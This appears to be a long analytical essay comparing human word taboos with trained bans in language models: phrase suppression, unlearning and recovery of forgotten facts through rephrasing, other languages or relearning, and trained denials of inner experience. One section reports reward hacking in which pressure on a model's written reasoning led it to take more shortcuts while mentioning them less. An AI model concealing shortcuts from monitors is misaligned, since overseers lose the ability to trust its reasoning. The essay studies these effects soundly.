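The strength $s$ runs from 0, which means no ban, to 1, which is in effect a complete one. Anything in between is a soft ban. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, the strength is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The ban changes the first figure to

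$$0.99 \times 10^{-10 \cdot 0.2} = 0.0099$$

"Tapestry" is a hundred times less likely than before, but "Mural" is still about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry". The program discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word, so only "Tapestry" is left, and the model writes it despite the ban.

With the same numbers, "Mural" would become a candidate at a strength of about 0.23 and overtake "Tapestry" at about 0.33. The essay would then open with the wrong subject. A strict ban can therefore force a substitution that leaves the sentence fluent but false. Speakers of Jalnguy avoided this risk because their replacement words had agreed meanings.

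In tests on stories, Paech and colleagues got the best balance at a strength of 0.4. That setting kept out 90 per cent of the banned patterns in ordinary writing but let them through when a prompt required a particular phrase three times. At that strength, "Mural" would have replaced "Tapestry" in the example, so the alternatives to the required phrases were presumably even less likely than the alternatives to "Tapestry".

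### Punishing a word during training

The soft ban also produces training examples. Each time the program backtracks from a banned phrase, it records the phrase's first token and the plausible alternatives at that point. Paech and colleagues used these records to train the ban into the model's weights.

A standard method for examples of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred text and a rejected one. It rewards only an increase in the preferred text's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred text falls from a probability of 0.30 to 0.20 while the rejected one falls from 0.50 to 0.05. The preferred text has gone from 0.6 times as likely as the rejected one to four times as likely, so by this measure the training has succeeded. But the total probability of all other texts has grown from 0.20 to 0.75, and no example determined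 which of them would become more likely.

A model can also retain the text it learns to reject. An experiment from 2023 demonstrated this with random passwords, each 16 tokens long and drawn from 26 possible tokens. DPO trained a very small model to make certain passwords unlikely. Further training then taught the model to produce 95 per cent of those passwords after a special cue. The cue also made the remaining 5 per cent more likely, although training had only ever punished them. At the best moment in training, their tokens were on average 13 per cent more likely than chance, and because

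$$1.13^{16} \approx 7$$

a whole password was about seven times as likely as a random guess would make it. That is still a minute probability, and the effect appeared only in some models and under contrived conditions. It did establish that a model can learn the content of a text from punishment alone.

Later work has focused more on how punishment affects the rest of the model's writing. Paech and colleagues cite evidence that DPO can make the preferred text less likely, as in the invented figures above, and can narrow a model's vocabulary. In their own tests on gemma-3-12b, DPO reduced word variety to between 74 and 91 per cent of its original level.

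Their alternative, final token preference optimisation, promotes several replacements at once. It stops promoting each one once that replacement's score exceeds the banned token's by a margin, 2 by default. Under softmax, a lead of 2 makes the replacement $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the banned token. A penalty also keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

In one run with the default settings, the banned tokens' scores fell by 3.93 on average and the replacements' scores rose by 1.23. This combined shift of 5.16 multiplies the odds in favour of a typical replacement by about 170. The run removed 85 per cent of the banned patterns with no loss of writing quality. When the researchers raised the margin so far that it had almost no effect, training removed 98 per cent of the patterns, but the model's output degenerated into single words repeated over and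 over.

The successful versions could still produce a banned phrase when a prompt required it, much as speakers may avoid a word in certain company but use it elsewhere.

### What the models wrote instead

The program collected the replacements from the model's own plausible next words at that point. Names such as Nadia and Freya replaced "Elara", so one banned word had several substitutes. Readers cannot detect the ban from the new name, because a princess called Nadia does not stand for a princess called Elara. The closest human parallel is a taboo on the form of a name, which leaves people free to choose any other name.

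Paech and colleagues do not count the replacements, so "Nadia" may have become as common as "Elara" once was. They found that the variety of words in gemma-3-12b stayed between 95 and 101 per cent of the original level, which offers some reassurance. However, that figure largely reflects variety within a passage and would hardly change if every story had a Nadia in it.

A comparison across many texts is more informative. The researchers listed the words and phrases that each model overused, did the same for human authors, and measured how much the lists differed. The retrained Gemma came closer to the human authors than any other model they tested. It had evidently not picked up a large new set of typical machine phrases, though a comparison of 200 items could easily miss a few newly overused ones.

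In its second round, the pipeline generates new text under the first ban and looks for overused phrases again. According to comments in the configuration file, extra rounds catch phrases that emerge after the initial ban, so the designers expected some to appear. But the settings published for a list of about 2,000 items allow no additions in later rounds, which kept any replacement phrases off the list.

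According to Paech and colleagues, Jon and colleagues observed a different kind of replacement in 2023, in which machine translation models could get round a ban with small changes in spelling or closely related word forms. Nguni wives used much the same technique when they altered the sounds of a forbidden word, and a reader can recover the original word from the model's version just as easily.

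### When training scores the reasoning

Reinforcement learning can suppress words without anyone listing them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google later analysed one training run in which the scoring put pressure on that written reasoning. The aim was to find out how this pressure affected reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

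According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

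In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them, although the run was small and not part of any production model.

If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

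The terms also declined faster than the admissions. They fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell from 88.8 to 63.6 per cent, a relative drop of 28 per cent. The model may have mentioned shortcuts more briefly, or it may have begun to describe them in words that were not on Google's list. The second possibility would be circumlocution that emerged from scoring alone, with no examples to copy, which the guessing-game models cannot demonstrate. The two figures may also measure different things, so only the wording of the reasoning could settle the matter.

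OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the effects.

If mentioning a shortcut lowered the score, the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning. Human taboos on speech often change only what people mention. A Labuk Kadazan hunter who says he is off to collect rattan still goes hunting. The evidence of what he did is in what he brings home, just as the remaining evidence in the Google run was in the solutions.

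## Models trained to forget: whether the name or the knowledge goes

The guessing-game models learned to withhold a word, such as "moon", but could still describe what it meant. Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge itself, which would leave a model unable to give hints about the moon. Several 2026 studies, mostly of small open models, tested how much knowledge common unlearning methods remove. The knowledge often came back when researchers asked in a different way.

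### How unlearning works

Developers start with two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) wanted models to forget Elon Musk. Their forget set had 300 questions and answers, which a Google model wrote from Wikipedia text under instructions to name him explicitly. The retain set covered similar people and general tasks.

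Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training backwards. Fine-tuning pushes each token's score in proportion to $y_j - p_j$, and gradient ascent reverses the sign:

$$p_j - y_j$$

Suppose the forget set continues "So long and thanks for" with "the", which has a probability of 0.33. The push is now −0.67 for "the", +0.44 for "all", +0.15 for "your" and +0.08 for "that". The lost probability therefore goes mainly to the alternatives that were already likely, whether or not they are true. The push also grows as the method succeeds. Once the probability of "the" has fallen to 0.01, the push on it is −0.99, and nothing in the formula stops it. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes the result as catastrophic collapse, in which training erases related abilities and the model often produces gibberish.

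Gradient difference trains the model both to give lower probability to the answers in the forget set and to perform well on the retain set. Maharjan and Liu's version penalises any change in the model's predictions on the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. Let $r$ be the current probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability before unlearning. Compared with gradient ascent, the push has a strength of

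$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r = 1$, so $w = 1$ and the two methods are equally strong. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, $r = 10^{-20}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value Maharjan and Liu used, $r^{\beta}$ is then 0.01 and the push drops to 2 per cent of its original strength. They combined NPO with the same penalty on the retain set.

All three methods adjust the probability of particular answers, so Yoon, Jun and No classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing outputs rather than true unlearning. They cite studies in which a little more fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision, brought back supposedly forgotten information.

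### A person described without a name

Maharjan and Liu tested whether a model could still connect two facts about a person when the question left out the name. One question describes someone who founded the Boring Company, a tunnelling firm, in 2017. The correct answer is that the same person provided the initial idea and money for SolarCity. Each question has four options, so chance is 25 per cent. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and field as the correct person, and within 25 years of them, to stop the model from using those differences to rule options out.

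The main experiment covered one person, Musk, and two models. Qwen3-8B reasons in writing before it answers, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model. The researchers kept only questions that, before unlearning, the model had answered correctly by explicitly identifying Musk, so the starting scores of 100 per cent result from this selection. The last column shows perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so higher numbers are worse.

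| Model and method | Correct about Musk | Reasoning names Musk | Correct about similar people | Perplexity on general material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 58% | 94% | 77% | 13.1 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 69% | 90% | 74% | 11.6 |
| Qwen, NPO | 65% | 92% | 76% | 34.2 |
| Llama, before | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 39% | 0% | 48% | 57.5 |
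| Llama, gradient difference | 40% | 3% | 52% | 27.2 |
| Llama, NPO | 35% | 36% | 37% | 82.3 |

On direct questions, NPO appeared to work very well in Qwen. Perplexity on the answers in the forget set rose from 2.5 to 2,531, which means that a typical token of the right answer fell from a probability of about 40 per cent to 0.04 per cent. Yet the same model still chose the right fact about the unnamed Musk 65 per cent of the time. If it guessed at random whenever it could not work out the answer, and worked out a share $k$ of the answers, its score would be

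$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 65 per cent gives a $k$ of about 53 per cent. By the same calculation, Llama could work out only 13 to 20 per cent.

When Qwen named Musk in its reasoning, it was following instructions. The prompt told it to work out which person the question described, and the prompt's worked example named Marie Curie. The result shows that Qwen could still identify Musk from a description after training had made direct answers about him very unlikely, but not that it would name him without such instructions.

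The name also seems to help the model connect the facts. Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name in its reasoning, which lowered its score from 100 to 63 per cent. They did not test an unrelated prohibition, so part of the drop may come from the extra instruction. But names also help much stronger models that have unlearned nothing. GPT-5.4 answered 78 per cent of questions about lesser-known actors when the questions included the actor's name and 57 per cent when they did not.

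The ban in Qwen therefore applied mainly to questions that named Musk, as those in the forget set did. A human taboo on a name has a similar scope.

A second experiment used NPO to train Qwen to forget well-known and obscure people from technology, tennis and acting. Afterwards, the well-known people's names still appeared in the model's reasoning 74 to 92 per cent of the time, while the obscure people's names never did. The model still answered 60 to 90 per cent of the questions about the obscure people correctly. The figures for well-known technology people are identical to those for Musk, so the experiment may have covered as few as six people.

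Maharjan and Liu interpret the results for obscure people as a hidden link between facts that survives without the name. However, before any unlearning, Qwen scored 56.7 per cent on questions about obscure technology figures both with and without their names. Because removing the names did not change the score, the model may have been matching topics, such as pairing one fact about microchips with another. High scores on such questions are weak evidence that it retains knowledge of the person.

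### How much of the loss is general damage

After gradient ascent, Llama never named Musk and its score was not far above chance. This looks closer to real forgetting, but Llama had also lost much of what it knew about similar people, whom it was supposed to remember.

Subtracting the drop in score on the others from the drop on Musk gives a rough measure of how much forgetting was specific to him. Under gradient ascent, Llama's score fell by 61 points on Musk and 52 on the others. Under NPO, it fell by 65 and 64 points, so almost none of the forgetting was specific to Musk. Qwen forgot somewhat more selectively under gradient ascent, with drops of 42 and 23 points, but under gradient difference the drops were 31 and 26. Qwen's percentages are consistent with a test of 77 questions about Musk, on which five points would be about four questions.

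Some of the loss on similar people could be forgetting that spread from Musk, rather than general damage. But Llama's perplexity on general material became 6 to 17 times worse, which suggests that general damage was at least a large part of it. Maharjan and Liu also tracked Qwen during training. Its direct answers deteriorated almost at once, but Musk's name kept appearing in its reasoning until the whole model began to break down.

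Unlearning can also damage a model's handling of a word itself. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B unlearn the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, then asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After unlearning with an older set of training data, five of the six methods produced wrong answers or gibberish, because "Challenger" had appeared only in the forget set. Training meant to ban an event had partly banned a word, much as the emperor Gaozong's rule affected people who merely had one of the characters in their own names.

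### Sentence patterns that hide a name

Training can also suppress the sentence around a fact more than the fact itself. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used TOFU, a standard set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers took a copy of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned all 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. One question is about the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The answer repeats most of the question and ends with the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

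The researchers measured how unlikely each part of the answer became during unlearning. The stock phrases became less likely than the names, and the gap widened as training went on. To check that the stock phrases were what blocked the answer, they supplied the opening, from "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City" up to "is". The model then completed about 90 per cent of the names correctly, so the ban covered a way of starting the sentence. The nearest human case is probably Kwaio, where some words were off limits only in certain constructions.

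This narrow scope makes the ban easy to undo by accident. The researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model on name questions about other authors, whom it had not been trained to forget. After 23 training steps, it again produced 80 per cent of the forgotten names. When they instead fine-tuned it on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, it produced none of the names after 47 steps, even though the questions contained them. Models that had learned to refuse or to answer "I don't know" recovered even faster.

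Another test used a biochemistry text about the enzyme ACE. The researchers kept its sentence structure but replaced the informative words with nonsense, so that enzymes became caravans and cells became viaducts. About 24 steps of training on the altered text almost fully restored the forgotten facts. But the altered text still contained the name ACE, so sentence structure may not fully explain the recovery.

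When the researchers used GPT-4o to rephrase the forget questions in many different ways, unlearning suppressed the names as well. After 25 steps, supplying the opening drew out 30 per cent of the names, and after further training it drew out none. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it kept more of what it was supposed to remember, and its average score on the retain set rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

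### The same fact in another language

A fact can also survive in a language that the forget set does not use. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested this with 174 combinations of language and script. They taught small models TOFU's invented facts in one language, made them unlearn the facts in that language, and then asked about them in the others. For comparison, they trained a reference model that never saw the facts to be forgotten. The share of the knowledge still accessible is

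$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where $p_{FT}$ is the probability of the right answer before unlearning, $p_U$ is the probability afterwards and $p_O$ is the probability in the reference model. If these are 0.80, 0.41 and 0.02, then $R = 0.5$, and half the knowledge is still accessible. The table gives the opposite, the percentage removed, and covers only languages in which the model could use the fact in the first place. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set.

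| Method | Removed in the training language | Removed in other languages, on average | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

Unlearning therefore carries over to other languages, but unevenly, and even the script matters. The researchers made a model unlearn facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers in native script. One question was about which genre an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, mainly wrote in. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it was in native script.

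People also switch languages to get round a taboo, as a Guugu Yimidhirr man could by saying the English word "axe" to his sister. English speakers do something similar when they use the formal word "faeces" with a doctor, and in both cases everyone accepts the substitute.

Unlike the loopholes in a human taboo, the model's are accidental. Hindi in native script gets around the ban because the training did not reach it, not because anyone decided to allow it. Unlearning a fact in one language also usually made it less accessible in others, whereas avoiding the Guugu Yimidhirr word for an axe did not make the English word any harder to say. A trained ban is broader than a ban on a form but narrower than a ban on a concept, and how broad it is depends on the training method.

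Unlearning a fact in every relevant language closes most of the gap but has a drawback. Skow and colleagues took models that had learned facts in six languages and asked about those facts in all six.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that revealed the whole fact | Answers that were gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% |
| The best three | 20% | 13% |
| All six | 14% | 17% |

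The researchers picked the best three after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance would probably do worse. Damage to facts the model was supposed to keep was about the same with English alone as with all six languages, but with all six, answers about the forgotten facts more often made no sense. A user who gets gibberish only when asking about one author has good reason to suspect that someone has tampered with the model on that subject.

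### What full avoidance costs

Peleg and colleagues provide the best evidence that unlearning can hide a subject completely without wrecking the model, although the Llama results might suggest otherwise. They drew up 25 facts about the Challenger disaster and asked about each in three ways. Direct questions named the disaster, reverse questions gave the fact and asked for the event, and indirect questions left the event unnamed, for example by referring to the disaster of January 1986. Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as forgotten only if the model didn't reveal it in response to any of its questions.

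After NPO with the older training data, the model still produced 96 per cent of the facts it was meant to forget, mostly in reply to reverse questions. With new data that included reverse questions and a wide range of related facts to keep, the figure fell to 12 per cent. The researchers' own method, JensUn++, reduced it to zero, including on indirect questions, which never appeared in training. Accuracy on the facts to be kept fell from 51.1 to 50.5 per cent with JensUn++ and to 39.8 per cent with NPO, so the method mattered as well as the data.

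Judging by these numbers, unlearning can hide a fact from many kinds of question without much general damage. This is not full avoidance, because JensUn++ trains the model to refuse. When asked about a celebrity's private life in one example, the model replied that it could not verify the information. Methods that only make the right answer less likely do not control what replaces it. Asked the same question, the model trained with NPO invented a different scandal, which hides the fact but spreads a falsehood about a real person.

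Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried to weaken a model's internal representation of a person. Their method, ERUF, looks for a pattern of activity that distinguishes prompts about that person from other prompts, dampens it, and then trains the model to make the dampening permanent. They tested whether indirect prompts, such as aliases, descriptions, relationships and other languages, could still elicit information about the person. In Llama-3.1-8B, these prompts succeeded 64 per cent of the time before unlearning and 20 per cent afterwards. Four other methods left the rate between 54 and 75 per cent. For descriptions alone, ERUF lowered the rate from 70 to 21 per cent.

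Most general abilities survived, though scores on two standard tests fell by about four points, and the method also suppressed some musicians it should have left alone. The result looks much more like selective forgetting than Llama's collapse in the Musk experiment did, but one recovery attempt in five still worked.

With this method, Qwen and DeepSeek reasoning models with 8 billion parameters gave the person's name in at most about 3 per cent of answers. But words associated with the person became 11 and 6 times as likely, respectively, at the start of an answer, as one would expect of a model that had learned to talk around someone. Mahmood and colleagues measured probabilities, though, so the finished answers may not have contained more hints. In Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, by contrast, the associated words became much less likely, so this kind of forgetting may be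 easier in larger models.

None of these studies gave the models an ordinary writing task and checked whether the forgotten subject appeared indirectly, as Holtzman and West did with secret words in stories. Most of the tests were questions, and a model can fail to answer a question about Challenger but still write a story in which an astronaut dies 73 seconds after launch. Testing for full avoidance would require writing tasks and a comparison model that had never learned the subject.

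Skow and colleagues compared unlearned models with a model that had never seen the facts, and found that unlearning can go too far. In languages other than the one used for unlearning, gradient difference removed 111 per cent of the acquired knowledge on average, which means the right answer became less likely than in the model that had never seen the fact. Such excessive avoidance can reveal what a model is avoiding, as it did with GPT-5.4 in the story experiment.

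## Models trained to deny inner experience

When a user asks a chatbot whether it is conscious, it often replies with some version of "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings." Developers have reason to want this answer, because a chatbot that claims to feel things can reinforce a user's delusions or win more trust than it deserves. If training produced the answer, it is a trained ban in products people use every day, unlike the bans on "moon" and Elon Musk, which existed only in small models that researchers had altered for an experiment.

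Researchers can study what this ban covers without knowing whether models have experiences, just as they can study what a taboo on the word "tiger" covers without knowing whether a tiger is nearby.

### Where the denials come from

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually infer denial training from what the models say. The research institute Allen AI did publish the training data for its model OLMo 2, and Šekrst (2026) counted phrases in it for *Who Put the I in AI?*. The table's figures for web text are approximate because they come from a close substitute for the data OLMo 2 was trained on.

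| Occurrences per billion tokens | "as an AI language model" | "I don't have feelings" | "I don't have time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for the initial training | 0.28 | 2.9 | 366 |
| Example conversations for fine-tuning | 2,664 | 175 | 106 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 4,907 | 203 | 165 |

Given the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 nearly always continued with "access" and gave "feelings" a probability of 0.001. Fine-tuning on the example conversations raised the probability of "feelings" to 0.25.

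Training on pairs of answers then made the model less likely to claim an inner life. When Šekrst asked directly about experiences, the model claimed them in 30 per cent of its answers before any fine-tuning, 25 per cent after training on example conversations and 12 per cent after training on the pairs. Denials rose from 41 to 44 and then 61 per cent. The model already denied experiences fairly often before fine-tuning, so training made an existing answer more common and standardised its wording.

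### Denials across 115 models

The largest survey of such denials is DenialBench, which DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, ran on 115 models from more than 25 providers. It consists of 4,595 conversations, about 40 for each model, and each conversation has three turns:

1. The model says which creative-writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment".
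2. It writes a piece in response to that prompt.
3. It describes the texture of its thinking during the task, then rates it on 16 scales, one of which runs from "simulated" to "authentic". The introduction to this survey cites research on introspection and encourages an honest answer.

Another language model judged whether the answers in the first and third turns denied having preferences or experiences, hedged, or engaged with the question. A denial scores 1, a hedge 0.5 and anything else 0. If $s_1$ and $s_3$ are a conversation's scores in those two turns, a model's denial rate over $n$ conversations is

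$$d = \frac{1}{2n}\sum (s_1 + s_3)$$

The public leaderboard shows $100(1-d)$. A model that readily picks a prompt and then denies everything in the survey scores 50, as does a model that hedges in both turns. DeTure acknowledges that the judge can give "the question is genuinely uncertain" the same label as a flat denial.

Models denied having preferences in 11.4 per cent of first turns and denied experiences in 18.0 per cent of surveys. In each turn, 84 of the 115 models made such denials in at most a quarter of conversations, although DeTure writes of a quiet consensus among major developers that models should make them. Meta's Llama models, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever did. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models did so 82 to 95 per cent of the time in both turns. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5 per cent in the first turn to 85 per cent in the survey, and Kimi-K2.5's rose from 2.5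 to 100 per cent.

Denial rates were often similar among models from the same provider, which suggests that company policy strongly influences them. OLMo 2 models denied having inner experience 82 to 87 per cent of the time. For that family, at least, Šekrst's counts confirm that the fine-tuning data contained many instances of the standard disclaimer.

Models that had denied having preferences in the first turn went on to deny experiences in 52 to 63 per cent of surveys, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for the rest. DeTure calls the first denial the dominant predictor of the second. However, a large gap would appear even if the first answer had no influence on the second, simply because the data mix very different models. Suppose one model denies 90 per cent of the time in each turn and another 5 per cent, with the two turns independent in both. If each has the same number of conversations,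 the rate of later denial after a first denial is

$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.05^2}{0.9 + 0.05} \approx 86\%$$

and after no first denial it is

$$\frac{0.1 \cdot 0.9 + 0.95 \cdot 0.05}{0.1 + 0.95} \approx 13\%$$

Comparing conversations with the same model would show whether an early denial makes a later one more likely.

The totals also show that denials depend heavily on the question. Of the 825 surveys in which a model denied inner experience, 527 followed a first turn with no denial. A model may name a favourite writing prompt and still deny any experience of writing the piece.

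### Words or concepts

DeTure argues that denial training stops models from using words such as "consciousness" but leaves them drawn to the concept. The evidence is a random sample of 100 writing prompts from conversations in which the model had denied having preferences. A language model found six themes in them, including thresholds, impossible buildings and archives of things that never existed. One prompt was about "the pause between heartbeats" and another was about "the room you exist in when no one is prompting you". The language model concluded that this was "consciousness with the serial numbers filed off".

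If DeTure is right, the prompts are circumlocutions, and deployed models respond to a trained ban much as speakers of taboo languages do. "The room that exists between prompts" sounds like a description of an AI's inner life, but "the pause between heartbeats" could introduce a poem about almost anything.

The analysis's main weakness is that it had no matched sample from models that did not deny inner experience. Language models repeat images for many reasons. In the story experiment by Holtzman and West, Sonnet set most of its stories in a lighthouse whatever its secret word was. If models that talk freely about their preferences also return to libraries of unwritten books, the libraries are not evidence of a ban. A language model asked to find themes in 100 imaginative prompts will also find some, whether or not a suppressed subject connects them.

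In DenialBench, models that had denied having preferences chose a consciousness-related prompt 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.2 per cent for the others. DeTure attributes the difference to avoidance of vocabulary. But avoiding certain words would not by itself keep a prompt from being counted as consciousness-related. A prompt counted if it contained certain keywords or if a classifier rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for its subject, and a prompt "substantially about awareness, identity, or nature of mind" earned a 4 whatever words it used.

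If the ban affected only words, both groups would write about consciousness equally often, and the classifier's ratings could account for at most 30.8 per cent of prompts in either group. The remaining 22.4 points among the non-deniers would have to come from prompts that contained a keyword but were not mainly about consciousness. Those prompts would make up 42 per cent of all the prompts counted for that group, which seems like a lot. This rough calculation is not decisive, because the classifier may have given higher ratings to prompts with the right vocabulary, but it seems more likely than not that the deniers avoided the subject to some extent.

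Models that deny inner experience still wrote about the topic, and three in ten of their prompts counted as consciousness-related. Because most of their prompts did not, it is hard to reconcile these results with the claim that the whole collection is a disguised self-portrait. This comparison also mixes different models, and those that deny most may write different prompts for reasons unrelated to the denial.

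DeTure also found fewer denials in the survey after consciousness-related prompts. Among models that had already denied having preferences, the denial rate was 52.1 per cent after such prompts and 62.8 per cent after others. Among the remaining models, the rates were 9.8 and 16.2 per cent. The models chose their own subjects, and DeTure considers it simpler to suppose that one cause affects both the choice and the denial than that writing about minds loosens the ban.

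### A ban that depends on who is speaking

Asking whether the ban covers words or concepts may leave out its most important part, which is whose experience the model is describing. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave models questionnaire items about inner life and had them answer once as themselves and once as a typical person. One set of items covered distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. The other covered warmth, absorption and meaning.

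In a group of 41 models, the quarter that reported the least distress scored 0.19 for agreement with distress items, on a scale from 0 to 1. When answering as a person, these models scored 0.47. The quarter that reported the most distress barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. The models that reported the least distress could therefore still describe it when answering as a person.

A larger study of 206 open models included versions of some models from before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on the distress items fell from 0.47 before that training to 0.08 afterwards. Its score when answering on behalf of a person was slightly below its score for itself before the training and 0.37 above it afterwards, so its answers for a person must have stayed roughly the same. Similarly, among the Chrau of Vietnam, an applicant filling out a government form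 may not say their parents' names, but a companion can say them.

Training did, however, increase some claims to an inner life. In 62 of 67 before-and-after pairs, it increased agreement with the items about warmth and absorption, such as "even little things can make me happy", by 0.20 on average. On the distress items, the average change was close to zero, with large differences between companies. Many assistants thus seem to learn which feelings they may claim, rather than a blanket ban on inner experience. The size of these changes is uncertain because the untrained models could answer only with numbers, while the finished assistants replied in their usual chat format.

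That format also has an effect. A chat template is a set of hidden markers showing whose turn it is to speak. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight small models with and without the template, using prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?"

| Version of the model | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that claim experience |
|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 12% | 5.5% |
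| After training, without the template | 36% | 15% |
| After training, with the template | 53% | 1% |

The closest human parallel is Jalnguy, a style that a Dyirbal man switched to when his mother-in-law came within earshot. The template similarly triggers a style the model has already learned. But a Dyirbal man returned to everyday speech when his mother-in-law left, while the models still produced disclaimers in about a third of their answers without the template, so part of the ban does not depend on the format.

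### Whether the ban spreads to other minds

A model that learns to deny having a mind could also become less willing to attribute minds to anything else. Human taboos often spread from the banned word to others, usually ones that sound like it, but the model's denial would spread to claims with related meanings.

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B and two small Gemma models to rate from 0 to 10 how far various things have intentions, emotions, free will or consciousness. They then repeated the questions after two changes to the models' internal activity. One removed a pattern associated with refusing harmful requests, which gives an estimate of how the model would answer without safety training. The other added a pattern that distinguishes claims of consciousness from denials. In 2023,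 500 people in the United States had answered most of the same questions.

| Average rating | Ordinary model | Refusal pattern removed | Consciousness pattern added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Cars, televisions and other technology | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Mountains, trees, the ocean and the wind | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
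| Animals | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Humans | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | not asked |

The ordinary models agreed closely with people about chatbots, technology and nature, but gave animals much lower ratings than people did. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses a model's tendency to attribute minds to animals, along with its claims about itself. They consider this harmful because many animals quite plausibly have minds and a chatbot can influence what its users think of animals. Belief in God and the supernatural also rose after both changes. Scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs stayed about the same, so a model can become less inclined to attribute minds and still be able to reason about them.

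The shortfall for animals comes from the Gemma models, which rated them at about 3. Llama rated them at 6.2, almost exactly the human average.

The two changes also probably did not restore a hidden belief. With the consciousness pattern added, the models rated televisions and cars nearly as high for mind as fish and cows, and every category scored between 6.8 and 7.5. A general push towards higher ratings would produce the same result, and would also explain why belief ratings rose for all 13 supernatural items, including werewolves and the Loch Ness monster.

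Kim and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation inside Llama. They measured the angle between the model's pattern for refusal and its pattern for attributing minds, before and after assistant training. The angle widened from 100 to 110 degrees, so the two patterns became more opposed. When they replaced the mental questions with physical ones, such as whether a robot is durable, they found no significant change. This makes a specific link between refusal and attributing minds more plausible, but the evidence covers only one model. Including physical questions in the survey itself would have tested the ratings more directly.

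Even if the link is real, the model's denial of its own mind may not cause the lower ratings for animals. When Kim and colleagues removed the refusal pattern from Gemma-2-9B, its rating of its own consciousness rose only from 0.00 to 0.15, while its rating for animals rose from 2.9 to 4.1. In that model, safety training may have lowered both ratings separately. Kim and colleagues agree that whether self-denial plays a causal role has not been tested.

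### Whether the denials hide a different belief

People who observe a name taboo still know the name. Similarly, a model that denies having experiences might still represent itself as having them. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) present evidence that some do in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Depending on the model, 66 to 100 per cent of the answers described an experience.

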